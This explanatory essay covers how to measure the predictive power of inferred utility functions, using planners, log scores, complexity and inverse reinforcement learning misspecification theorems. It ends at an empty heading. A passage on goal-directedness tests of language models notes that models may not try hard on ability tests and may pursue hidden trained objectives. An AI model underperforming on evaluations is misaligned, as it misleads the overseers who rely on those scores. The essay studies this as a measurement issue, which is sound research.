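# Measuring how well an inferred utility function predicts an agent

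## What it means for a utility function to predict an agent

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An observer can't see this function directly, so they guess one that would explain the agent's behavior and use it to predict what the agent will do next. Economists do this with buyers and biologists with animals, and inverse reinforcement learning, a field of computer science, automates the guessing. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer an agent's goal, while measures of predictive power are meant to quantify how much a given guess helps with prediction.

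*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example. A mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and it can tell which. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it otherwise. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese presumably predicts its moves better than a coin flip would, but not perfectly, since it sometimes moves away. Measuring how much better requires a few definitions.

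### Policies, utility functions and planners

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's action in each situation. The mouse's policy has two lines: if the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2; if the cheese is on the right, these probabilities are swapped. The utility function for "it wants cheese" can be just as short, with +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

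The policy describes actions and the utility function values outcomes, so the values +1 and −1 alone don't imply that the mouse will move towards the cheese. It might want cheese but be bad at getting it. To predict the mouse's actions, the observer also needs a planner, a rule that takes a utility function and returns the behaviour to expect from an agent that has it. A perfectly optimising planner predicts that the mouse always goes to the cheese. A planner that ignores the utility function predicts an even split, and a perverse one, which always picks the worst option, predicts that the mouse always walks away. Many measures use a noisy planner, which favours better outcomes but doesn't always choose them.

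The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes much the same point in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a different mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Everyone knows which way it will go, but predicting this takes more than knowing that the mouse wants cheese. The observer must also assume that the mouse has noticed the cat and has the sense to act on what it has noticed. Dennett argues that without this assumption of rationality, the observer cannot rule out that the mouse will do something "utterly stupid", and so has no predictive power at all. He adds that any such prediction is relative to the agent's goals, constraints and information. If the earlier cheese mouse could neither see nor smell the cheese, it would have no reason to favour either side even if it were a perfect optimiser, and knowing that it wants cheese would not help an observer predict which way it went.

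An observer usually has only a finite record of the agent's behaviour, not its policy. For example, the record might show that a mouse went towards the cheese in eight of ten trials. A mouse that does so with probability 0.8 produces exactly that count about 30% of the time. But a mouse that flips a fair coin reaches eight or more in about 5% of such runs, so ten trials are not enough to be sure which mouse this is. The record also doesn't show what the mouse would do in situations that never came up.

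### Prediction as the test

Using prediction to test whether an agent has a goal needs justification, and the case for it comes largely from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). In what Dennett calls the intentional strategy, an observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds for a system "whatever its innards". On this view, ascribing a goal to an agent is justified to the extent that it helps predict the agent's behaviour.

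A utility function helps predict an agent only if it improves on a baseline, the prediction an observer could have made without any talk of goals. Dennett makes this comparison when he considers the lectern in his lecture room. One could describe the lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett disqualifies it because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

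The choice of baseline is open to dispute. Robert Nozick objected that Martians with superhuman physics could predict people particle by particle without ascribing goals to them, and asked whether people would then lack beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, and only a description in terms of goals groups those movements together. He says observers can choose whether to predict by ascribing goals, but whether that strategy would succeed is an objective fact.

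This fits a little awkwardly with Dennett's reason for ruling out the lectern, which depended on what a particular audience already knew. A measure has to either take the observer's knowledge into account or ignore it. MacDermott and colleagues ignore it by comparing every prediction with uniform random choice among the available actions, so that all observers get the same number. The lectern then scores zero, provided that staying put is the only action on its list. If "walk out" is added to the list, the lectern counts as an agent that reliably rejects an alternative, and it scores as high as a mouse that always finds the cheese. A fixed baseline removes the dependence on what the observer knows, but some of that dependence returns through how the situation is described.

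Others reject the idea that prediction is enough. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. On this view, a mouse that follows a fixed reflex and a mouse that represents cheese as something to get may differ in an important way even if they move identically. A purely behavioural measure gives both mice the same score. Dennett does not consider this a defect, but someone who wants to know what will happen when the cheese is replaced with something else may well disagree.

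### Accuracy, power and simplicity

"It wants cheese", combined with a planner, is one of many explanations of the mouse's behaviour. In *Goal-directedness*, Morgan Rogers treats behaviour as goal-directed when goals explain it better than other kinds of explanation do, and judges explanations by their accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity. Accuracy is how well the explanation's predictions match what the agent does. Explanatory power is how much behaviour the explanation rules out and how wide a range of conditions it covers. Simplicity depends only on the explanation's content and how hard it is to get predictions out of it, so unlike the other two, it can be assessed without looking at the behaviour.

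The criteria conflict even for the mouse. Take the record of ten trials, eight of them towards the cheese.

- "It wants cheese and always does what gets it" is short and bold, and wrong twice.
- A list of the ten moves is right every time. It has nothing to offer about the eleventh, and it gets longer with every trial.
- "It moves at random" is short, applies to any number of trials and can never be caught out, because it rules nothing out.
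- "It wants cheese but goes the wrong way one time in five" fits well and covers new trials. The price is an extra number, and it no longer forbids any single move.

I̶t̶ is tempting to call the last of these the obvious winner, but that judgement already assumes some rate of exchange between the criteria.

The criteria can also favour the wrong goal. Rogers describes a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and dies there. "It wants sugar" is surely the better explanation, but "it wants to be in the trap" ranks higher because the trap is where the wasp ends up. Similarly, for a weak chess player who mostly loses, "it is trying to lose" can outscore "it is trying to win". Rogers proposes adding the agent's limits to the explanation, such as how far ahead it can search, what it can perceive and what it wrongly believes, which amounts to a richer planner in the terms used above.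 This makes "it wants sugar" a viable explanation again, but also a longer one.

### Scores in bits

Trading accuracy against simplicity requires a common unit, and information theory has one in the bit.

The log score of a prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action actually taken. In base 2 the unit is the bit. A prediction of 0.8 for "towards" earns log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 bits when the mouse goes towards the cheese and log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 bits when it goes away, so its average over the mouse's policy is

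0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32) = −0.72 bits per move.

A coin-flip prediction scores −1 bit on every move. "It wants cheese", with a planner tuned to this mouse, averages −0.72 bits, which is 0.28 bits per move better. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make the scores −0.69 and −0.50 and the difference 0.19.) The perfect-optimiser model assigns probability zero to walking away from the cheese. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single move away makes its score minus infinity.

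The log score also rewards a prediction that narrows the options without picking one. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) remarks that treating a chess opponent as rational usually eliminates about ninety percent of the legal moves. An observer who would otherwise have given every legal move equal probability can then divide the probability equally among the remaining tenth. If the opponent always plays one of those moves, the observer's score improves by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per move.

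Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is, as the average of −log₂ of the probability of whatever happens. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain event has 0, and the mouse's choice between towards and away has 0.72. The best possible average log score is minus the entropy, which is the score from predicting with the true probabilities. The goal and its planner reach that score, −0.72, so they already capture everything about this mouse that its policy makes predictable, and what remains is the mouse's own randomness.

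With a finite record, the observer averages the log score over the recorded moves instead. This average is an unbiased estimate if the prediction is fixed in advance. MacDermott and colleagues also call the estimate of their measure unbiased, but their measure uses the best-fitting prediction from a family, and choosing that prediction using the same record makes the estimate too high on average. For example, a mouse that chooses its moves by flipping a fair coin should score zero. But in ten trials, its moves split five and five only about a quarter of the time. With any other split, either "it wants cheese" or "it hates cheese" predicts the recorded moves better than a coin flip, so the estimate is above zero. The error shrinks as the record grows.

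The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given object. A thousand repetitions of "left" have a short program, such as "print left a thousand times", while a list of a thousand coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. The exact length depends on the language chosen.

Dennett uses the same idea to say when a pattern is real. His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form regular bars with a few errors, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real when some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) applies the test to the interpretation instead of the data. Its test is whether a short program can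 compute our reading of a physical system as an instance of the pattern.

The mouse's record works like the dots, with "towards the cheese" as the rule and the wrong turns as exceptions. Suppose the goal and the error rate together take 20 bits to write down. Over ten trials, the explanation saves about 2.8 bits compared with the coin, which is less than the 20 bits needed to state it. Over a thousand trials, it saves about 278 bits, far more than the 20 needed. So whether "it wants cheese" is worth saying can depend on how many trials the observer has seen.

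### Numbers that change no preference

The utility function above gave +1 for cheese and −1 for none. Multiplying these values by 50 and adding 50 turns them into 100 and 0. For any utility function *U*, positive number *a* and number *b*, the expected value of *aU* + *b* is *a* times the expected value of *U*, plus *b*, so the options keep the same ranking. Both functions therefore describe the same preferences, and a good measure should give them the same score.

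Doubling every value in a utility function leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, so it should not change the score. It does change the score if the agent is modelled as a noisy planner with a fixed noise setting, because the model then predicts the preferred action more confidently when utility differences are larger. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that always finds the cheese. Converted to bits, the log score per move is −0.18 with the original utility function and −0.03 with every value doubled. For a mouse that finds the cheese with probability 0.8, doubling lowers the score from −0.76 to −1.18 bits, which is worse than the −1 bit for a coin flip. They avoid this by refitting the noise to each utility function, and they prove that rescaling or shifting the utility function then leaves their measure unchanged. Their proof also covers negative multipliers,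 which do reverse preferences, so a mouse that always flees the cheese scores as high on "it wants cheese" as one that always finds it. They mention a signed version of the measure that would distinguish the two.

To measure predictive power, an observer gives a utility function to a planner, which returns a predicted distribution over actions. A score compares that distribution with what the agent did. Comparing this score with that of a cruder baseline prediction gives the gain over that baseline. Some measures then subtract a complexity penalty for the length of the explanation. MacDermott and colleagues omit this penalty and guard against utility functions tailored to the agent's actions by limiting what a utility function may depend on.

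## Turning a utility function into predicted actions

If the mouse's utility is +1 for getting cheese and −1 for getting none, moving towards the cheese has an expected utility of +1 and moving away has an expected utility of −1. To predict what the mouse will do, an observer also has to assume a planner, which determines how the mouse chooses actions given these values. Two observers who agree on what the mouse wants will predict different behaviour if they assume different planners.

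A mistaken planner can cause errors in the inferred utility function as well as in the predicted actions. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call the planner a behavioural model and treat it as a function from utility functions to policies. They infer a utility function by running the planner backwards, from the agent's policy to a utility function that would have produced it.

### Perfect optimising

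The simplest planner always takes an action with the highest expected utility. It has no numbers to tune, and a single wrong turn by the mouse refutes it. When several actions tie, it gives the observer a set of policies instead of one. For example, if the cheese lies three squares to the right and three squares up on an open grid, there are 20 shortest routes, all optimal, and the planner has no rule for choosing between them. In the extreme case, a utility function gives every outcome the same value, so every policy is optimal and any behaviour optimises it perfectly.

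When several actions tie for best, observers commonly assume that the agent splits its choices equally among them. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep only the set of best actions and ignore how often the agent takes each, on the grounds that the split would not normally reveal anything about what it wants. This gives an odd result for the mouse, which sometimes walks away from the cheese. If the mouse is a perfect optimiser, walking away must be just as good as walking towards the cheese, so the observer has to conclude that the mouse doesn't care about cheese.

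### Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann planners

Noisy planners allow for mistakes. An epsilon-greedy planner assumes that the agent picks at random from all *n* available actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes the best action. The random pick can also land on the best action, so the best action has probability 1 − ε + ε/*n*, and every other action has probability ε/*n*. If the mouse has two moves and ε = 0.4, it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

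A Boltzmann planner, named after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape, makes the probability of an action depend on how good it is:

P(*a*) = exp(β·*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β·*U*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all available actions *b*, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches perfect optimising. For the mouse, the probability of moving towards the cheese is

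exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)),

which equals 0.8 when exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

The two planners make identical predictions about this mouse, so watching it longer in the same set-up wouldn't show which is right. Their predictions differ for a mouse that mostly runs away from cheese. If we assume this mouse wants cheese, an epsilon-greedy planner does no better than a coin flip, because it must give the best action at least an equal share of the probability. Under the same assumption, a Boltzmann planner with a negative β favours worse outcomes and fits the mouse's behaviour exactly.

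They also differ when there are more than two options. For example, the mouse might face three holes, with fresh cheese behind one, slightly stale cheese behind another and a cat behind the third.

| Behind the hole | Utility | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cheese | 1 | 0.525 | 0.933 |
| Stale cheese | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.033 |
| Cat | −10 | 0.00001 | 0.033 |

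With the Boltzmann planner, the mouse mostly makes mistakes that lose little utility, so it chooses almost evenly between the cheeses and almost never chooses the cat. With the epsilon-greedy planner, mistakes don't depend on the stakes, so the mouse chooses the cat as often as the stale cheese. If a real mouse picks the stale cheese, the log score is −1.1 bits for the Boltzmann prediction and −4.9 for the epsilon-greedy prediction. If it picks the cat, the scores are −16.8 and −4.9. Which planner predicts better depends on what kind of mistakes the agent makes, and the utility function doesn't specify that. Published measures also use different planners. MacDermott and colleagues use Boltzmann predictions for single decisions, and they note that Orseau and colleagues chose an epsilon-greedy planner for their 2018 definition of agency.

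### Where the Boltzmann formula comes from

The case for the Boltzmann planner rests on the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, an observer who knows only certain facts about a distribution should choose the most unpredictable distribution that fits them, because a more predictable one would assume something the observer doesn't know. MacDermott and colleagues take the known fact to be the agent's expected utility, meaning how well it does on average at getting what it supposedly wants.

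For one decision, the derivation takes a few lines. Let action *i* have expected utility *Uᵢ* and probability *pᵢ*. The observer wants the probabilities that maximise the entropy −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, subject to two conditions: the probabilities sum to 1, and the expected utility Σ *pᵢUᵢ* equals a given value *u*. (Natural logarithms keep the algebra short. Switching to bits multiplies the entropy by a constant and leaves the answer alone.) The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition, λ to the sum of the probabilities and β to the expected utility, and maximises

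−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* + λ(Σ *pᵢ* − 1) + β(Σ *pᵢUᵢ* − *u*).

Setting the derivative with respect to each *pᵢ* to zero gives

−ln *pᵢ* − 1 + λ + β*Uᵢ* = 0, so *pᵢ* = exp(λ − 1) · exp(β*Uᵢ*).

The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every action. The probabilities must sum to 1, so this factor equals 1/Σ exp(β*Uⱼ*), which gives the Boltzmann formula. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum.

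The derivation also shows that β is the amount of entropy the agent has to give up for each extra unit of expected utility. Unless all the utilities are equal, raising β always raises the expected utility, so every value of *u* strictly between the worst and the best has exactly one β. The best possible value corresponds to β = ∞, where the maximum entropy policy chooses the tied best actions with equal probability, whereas perfect optimising allows any choice among them.

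With only two moves, the principle makes no difference, because only one policy achieves the mouse's expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. With three holes, the principle is needed to select among policies with the same expected utility. The epsilon-greedy mouse in the table has an expected utility of 0.63. The Boltzmann mouse with the same expected utility has a β of about 0.26 and chooses fresh cheese, stale cheese and the cat with probabilities of about 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03. Its entropy is 1.16 bits, compared with 0.42 for the epsilon-greedy mouse. An observer who knew only the mouse's average utility would have no grounds for the epsilon-greedy prediction that it strongly prefers fresh cheese to stale.

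If the agent faces several situations and the observer fixes only its overall expected utility, the same algebra gives one β for all of them. The agent should then choose higher-utility options more reliably when more is at stake, which seems reasonable for many agents but is a substantive prediction. For sequential decisions, the calculation starts with the last decision and works backwards.

The principle describes what an observer should assume without further information, but agents may not err the way it assumes. People discount the future inconsistently and are systematically optimistic, among many other biases. Skalse and Abate cite work that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated with the standard planners.

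### Agents that are bad at getting what they want

Changing β can account for a careless agent, but not for one that fails the same way every time, like the trapped wasp and the losing chess player in *Goal-directedness*.

A made-up example shows why an ordinary planner mispredicts the wasp. Suppose the wasp values bringing syrup back to the nest at 10, bringing nectar from a flower at 2, and dying at 0. If its chance of escaping the trap is 1%, flying in has an expected utility of 0.1, and a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 gives flying in a probability of only 0.13. Raising β makes the prediction worse. But if the wasp wrongly believes its chance of escape is 90%, flying in has an expected utility of 9, and the same planner gives it a probability of 0.999. Only the assumed belief differs between the two cases, since the goal and the planner's noise are the same.

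Rogers allows for such beliefs by building explanations in layers. The bottom layer is a base model, the observer's own picture of the world, in which traps are correctly identified. Transforming the base model gives the explainer model, the picture that the explanation attributes to the agent. The goal comes next, followed by any limits on what the agent knows about its current state and on how well it reasons. The default at each layer is perfect rationality, and the explanation has to state any departure from it.

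Besides misjudging probabilities, an agent can have false beliefs about which things are the same. If an animal cannot tell poisonous berries, worth −100, from sweet ones, worth 2, it is sensible for it to avoid all berries once more than about one in fifty is poisonous. Passing up the sweet ones looks irrational to an observer who can tell them apart. An agent can also treat identical things as different. Rogers imagines a chess program, Shallow Green, that has memorised how to win certain endgames but treats its two knights as different pieces. It can reach one of these endgames and fail to recognise it because the knight on the board is not the one in the memorised position.

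Limited knowledge is different, since an agent can understand correctly how the world works and still be uncertain which situation it is in. In liar's dice, where players hide their dice from each other, even a player who understands the game perfectly has to guess the total. One useful measure of limited reasoning is the number of positions a chess player can examine per move. The player also needs some way of judging the positions at the end of its search, and a weak player might just count pieces. Including these limits makes "it wants to win" much more useful for predicting moves. In a position that is already lost against perfect play, every move has the same value to a planner that can see to the end of the game, so modeling the player this way doesn't predict which move it will choose. A model that looks two moves ahead and counts pieces predicts that the player will take an undefended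 queen, and a weak player probably will.

These additions make an explanation more complex. Rogers wants the complexity to include the transformation from base model to explainer model, the goal, and the description of the agent's limits, but not the unbiased calculations that follow from those limits. For the wasp, the added complexity might be only the bits needed to write down "it thinks it will escape nine times in ten". A more serious problem is that the explanation can stop depending on the goal. A good enough description of the shortcuts an agent uses is already a description of what it does, and Rogers sees no formal reason why it should have much to do with the explanation's original goal. Rogers conjectures that making any one layer complicated enough would fit any behaviour. An observer who attributes a false belief to the agent should therefore want evidence for it besides the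 failure it explains.

### Measuring ability separately

One such source of evidence is a separate test of what the agent can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, apply this to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. They argue that earlier measures, including that of MacDermott and colleagues, mix up goal-directedness with capability, and they define it as the extent to which an agent uses the abilities it has towards a given goal. If *R* is the total reward that an agent collects on a task, its goal-directedness is

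GD = (E[*R*, agent] − E[*R*, random]) / (E[*R*, best use of its abilities] − E[*R*, random]).

A score of 0 means the agent does no better than random choice, and a score of 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow. A score above 1 means the observer has underestimated those abilities.

The mouse in the running example has an expected reward of 0.6, and random choice gets 0. The example assumes that the mouse can tell where the cheese is, so it could get 1 by fully using its abilities, and its goal-directedness is 0.6. Now suppose a second mouse always follows its nose, which points to the correct side only 80% of the time. It also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, but 0.6 is the highest expected reward it could achieve, so its goal-directedness is 1. Because the two mice have the same policy, a measure that compares predictions with the policy alone gives both the same score,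 0.28 bits better than a coin flip. Distinguishing the mice requires testing how well each can smell the cheese.

Everitt and colleagues test models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It doesn't know their heights but can measure each block as often as it likes. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To estimate the best the model could do, the researchers also test it on measuring alone and record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations of a builder that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Other tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers while 20% of actions go wrong at random, and doing all of this without knowing the heights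 in advance. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a suboptimal tower. The score also separated ability from performance, as intended. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which towers to build, so their scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on that task even though they didn't do it perfectly.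 When told to "really go for it", Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the measuring task but remained far below its estimated ceiling.

The estimate of ability assumes that the model tries hard on the small tasks. Otherwise, the estimate will be too low and the goal-directedness score too high. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions, and Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given the models other objectives, such as keeping their answers short. A model that stops measuring early could therefore be unmotivated or could be trying to finish quickly. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the score captures a stable trait, but all the tasks involved blocks and the models are now old.

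### Reading an agent's beliefs

Evidence can also come from inside the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The model sees a whole grid written out as text and has to walk to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with six densities of walls from open floor to maze. There were ten grids for each combination of size and density, and the model walked each grid ten times. It made more wrong moves on larger and denser grids.

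To find out whether the model had misjudged where things were, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that uses the model's internal activity to predict what is in each square. They treated the resulting map as the model's beliefs about the grid. The map was about 70% accurate overall. It was vague about walls, but its best estimates of the model's own position and the goal's were on average within two squares of the truth. The researchers then compared each move with the best moves on both this map and the real grid. Averaged over the grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs account for a substantial share of the failures.

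That figure probably overstates how well the map explains the bad moves. There are only four moves, and more than one is often optimal, so an arbitrary wrong map would make some bad moves look optimal by chance. The decoded map also predicts the model's behaviour less well than the real grid does. Of all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the map and about 87% on the real grid. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced a blurry map to one location for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the share of moves that counted as optimal rose above the figure for the real grid. But allowing more locations also makes more moves count as optimal, so part of that gain comes from making less specific predictions.

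It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe finds. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity to move the goal or the agent, its choices changed only if they edited all the layers at once. Editing single layers at the positions where the probe worked had no effect. Some of the model's mistakes also seem to come more from a second goal than from false beliefs. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

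### What a wrong planner does to the inferred goal

Suppose that an epsilon-greedy mouse with ε = 0.1 is choosing between the three holes, and the observer wrongly assumes a Boltzmann planner with β = 1. The observer sees probabilities of 0.933 for fresh cheese and 0.033 each for stale cheese and the cat, and infers that fresh cheese is worth ln 28, or about 3.3, more than either alternative, and that the alternatives are worth the same. This correctly identifies the mouse's favourite, but the mouse is not indifferent between stale cheese and a cat. The log score doesn't reveal the mistake, because the observer still predicts the probabilities for the three holes perfectly. If someone takes the fresh cheese away, however, the mouse will choose the stale cheese 95% of the time, while the observer predicts an even split between that and the cat.

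Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that this example is typical. They ask which planners an agent could really have without an observer with unlimited data inferring a wrong goal. A goal is wrong if the inferred reward function has different optimal policies from the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks some pair of policies differently. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann planner still gets the optimal policies right if the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability, as the epsilon-greedy mouse does. To get the whole ranking right, the observer can be wrong only about β. An observer who assumes perfect optimising can be misled by any error about the planner. The same paper covers a planner for sequences of decisions that maximises a weighted sum of reward and entropy. An observer who assumes this planner still gets the ranking right if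 the weight is wrong, but not after any other mistake.

None of these planners is robust to a mistake about how actions change the situation, or about the discount rate, the factor by which the agent reduces the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike. It proves that any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce an inferred reward function at least 0.5 from the true one. This contradicts Skalse and Abate's presumption in 2022 that a nearly correct discount rate would at least give a similar ranking.

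The reason is that some changes to a reward function have no effect on behaviour. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and add γ′Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. For an agent with discount rate γ′, these additions cancel along any path, leaving an amount that depends only on where the agent started. An observer who assumes γ′ therefore can't tell whether the reward includes them. If the true rate is γ, however, each addition leaves a remainder of (γ′ − γ)Φ(*s*′) that does not cancel. With rates of 0.99 and 0.98, a Φ of 10,000 leaves a remainder of 100. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so a tiny error in the rate can have an enormous effect. Small errors about how actions change the situation can have the same effect.

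Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. With β = 1, a mouse that values cheese at +0.001 and its absence at −0.001 goes towards the cheese with probability 0.5005, while a mouse with the opposite preference does so with probability 0.4995. A slight error in the observed frequency is therefore enough to reverse the inferred goal. Excluding very small utilities doesn't help, because a mouse that assigns 100.001 to cheese and 100 to no cheese is also nearly indifferent. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose output varies continuously with the reward function, including the Boltzmann planner, has this problem if the observer allows all reward functions of some given size.

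These theorems concern the worst case among the permitted reward functions, so narrowing the set can weaken them. The 2022 paper gives the example of reward functions that reward only a single step. The discount rate then doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it does no harm. The mouse that cares only about reaching the cheese is a similar case. But the observer has to be sure that the narrower set contains the true goal.

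Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also prove a negative theorem. When actions vary continuously, then for any set of observations there is an agent whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one, but whose goal the observer gets badly wrong. The proof changes the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer saw, which they consider unlikely in practice. Their positive theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward function's unknown parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*. The expected squared error in those parameters is then at most 2/*c* times the divergence between the true and assumed policies. This divergence is the average log score lost by predicting with the assumed policy.

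Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, using simulated biases such as short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world works. Small errors in the planner did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and the same was true with a bias derived from real human play. This is evidence that the worst case is not typical, at least in those settings. The assumption behind the theorem can fail, though, and they give a simple navigation problem in which it does.

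Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it measures error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Two sets of numbers can be close and describe opposite preferences, as with the nearly indifferent mice. The objection is right, but how much it matters depends on the agent. For a Boltzmann planner with β = 1, where the only unknown is how much more the mouse values cheese than no cheese, and that difference lies between −2 and 2, *c* is about 0.105. If the observer's planner predicts 0.74 where the true figure is 0.8, the divergence is about 0.014 bits (0.01 in natural logarithms, which the theorem uses), and the bound allows a typical error of about 0.44. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the true difference is 1.39, so an error of that size would not reverse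 the inferred preference. For a mouse that does so 52% of the time, the difference is 0.08, and even a much smaller error could lead the observer to infer that it dislikes cheese.

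## Scoring the prediction, and what to compare the score with

An observer can score a planner's predictions by their distance from the agent's actual behaviour, or with the log score. Another approach is to ignore the predicted actions and measure how much utility the agent attained, on the assumption that an agent with a goal should do well at achieving it. All of these scores can mislead, and none means much until the observer knows what a cruder hypothesis would have scored.

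### Distance between predicted and actual behaviour

Suppose a mouse walks ten steps down a corridor, one square per step. Observer A predicts the route correctly but always places the mouse one square behind. Observer B places it exactly right on eight steps and four squares off on the other two.

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps wrong | 100% | 20% |
| Average distance in squares | 1 | 0.8 |
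| Average squared distance | 1 | 3.2 |

B scores better on the first two metrics and A on the third. A metric that compared only the shape of the two routes and ignored timing would give A a perfect score. Which metric is best depends on what the prediction is for, not on how the mouse behaves. Someone pointing a camera at the mouse can tolerate A's lag but not B's lapses, while A is useless to someone who has to name the exact square.

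When predictions are probabilities, some distances give exaggerated predictions a better score than true ones. For example, the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. If the error is the absolute difference between the predicted probability of "towards" and the outcome (1 for towards, 0 for away), predicting 0.8 gives an average error of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Predicting 1 gives an average error of only 0.2, so an observer who knows the true probability scores better by claiming certainty. Squaring the differences removes this incentive, because the average error is then 0.16 for predicting 0.8, 0.2 for predicting 1 and 0.25 for predicting 0.5. Statisticians call a score proper if predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Squared error and the log score are both proper.

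### What the log score does to overconfidence

Proper scores can still rank wrong predictions differently. Squared error ranks "the mouse always goes to the cheese" above a coin flip, but the log score ranks it infinitely far below because the mouse occasionally makes a wrong turn. An observer can avoid this by never predicting anything with certainty, but the score then depends heavily on how close to certainty the predictions are. For this mouse, a prediction of 0.99 averages −1.34 bits per move and a prediction of 0.999 averages −1.99, compared with −1 for the coin flip. Any prediction above about 0.96 scores worse than the coin flip, even though it is right about the mouse's goal.

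MacDermott and colleagues solve this problem by fitting the planner's noise to the agent. The score then no longer tests whether the observer knew how reliable the agent would be.

The log score is worth using despite its harshness, for two reasons. First, the scores for successive moves add up to the score for the whole record, so an observer can compare that total with the length of an explanation in bits. Second, when there are three or more possible actions, it is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the action taken. Squared error also depends on how the observer divided the remaining probability among the actions the agent didn't take.

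### The utility the agent attained

An observer can also score a goal by how well the agent achieved it. This helps when many policies are equally good. If a mouse can reach the cheese by any of 20 shortest routes, it gets full marks whichever it takes, whereas scoring by distance from one predicted route would penalise it for taking another.

A high score can be misleading because some goals are easy to achieve. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best, the mouse in the running example scores 0.8 on the goal of getting cheese. A mouse wandering at random in a box of 100 squares scores 0.99 on the goal of staying out of the north-east corner, and 1 on any goal that values every outcome equally.

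Everitt and colleagues subtract what random choice would attain, which lowers the wandering mouse's score to 0. But they also divide by the best the agent could have done, which hides how hard the goal was. A burglar who works out the code to a safe with a million combinations and opens it at the first attempt scores 1, the same as a mouse that always picks the correct one of two sides.

### Yudkowsky's optimisation power

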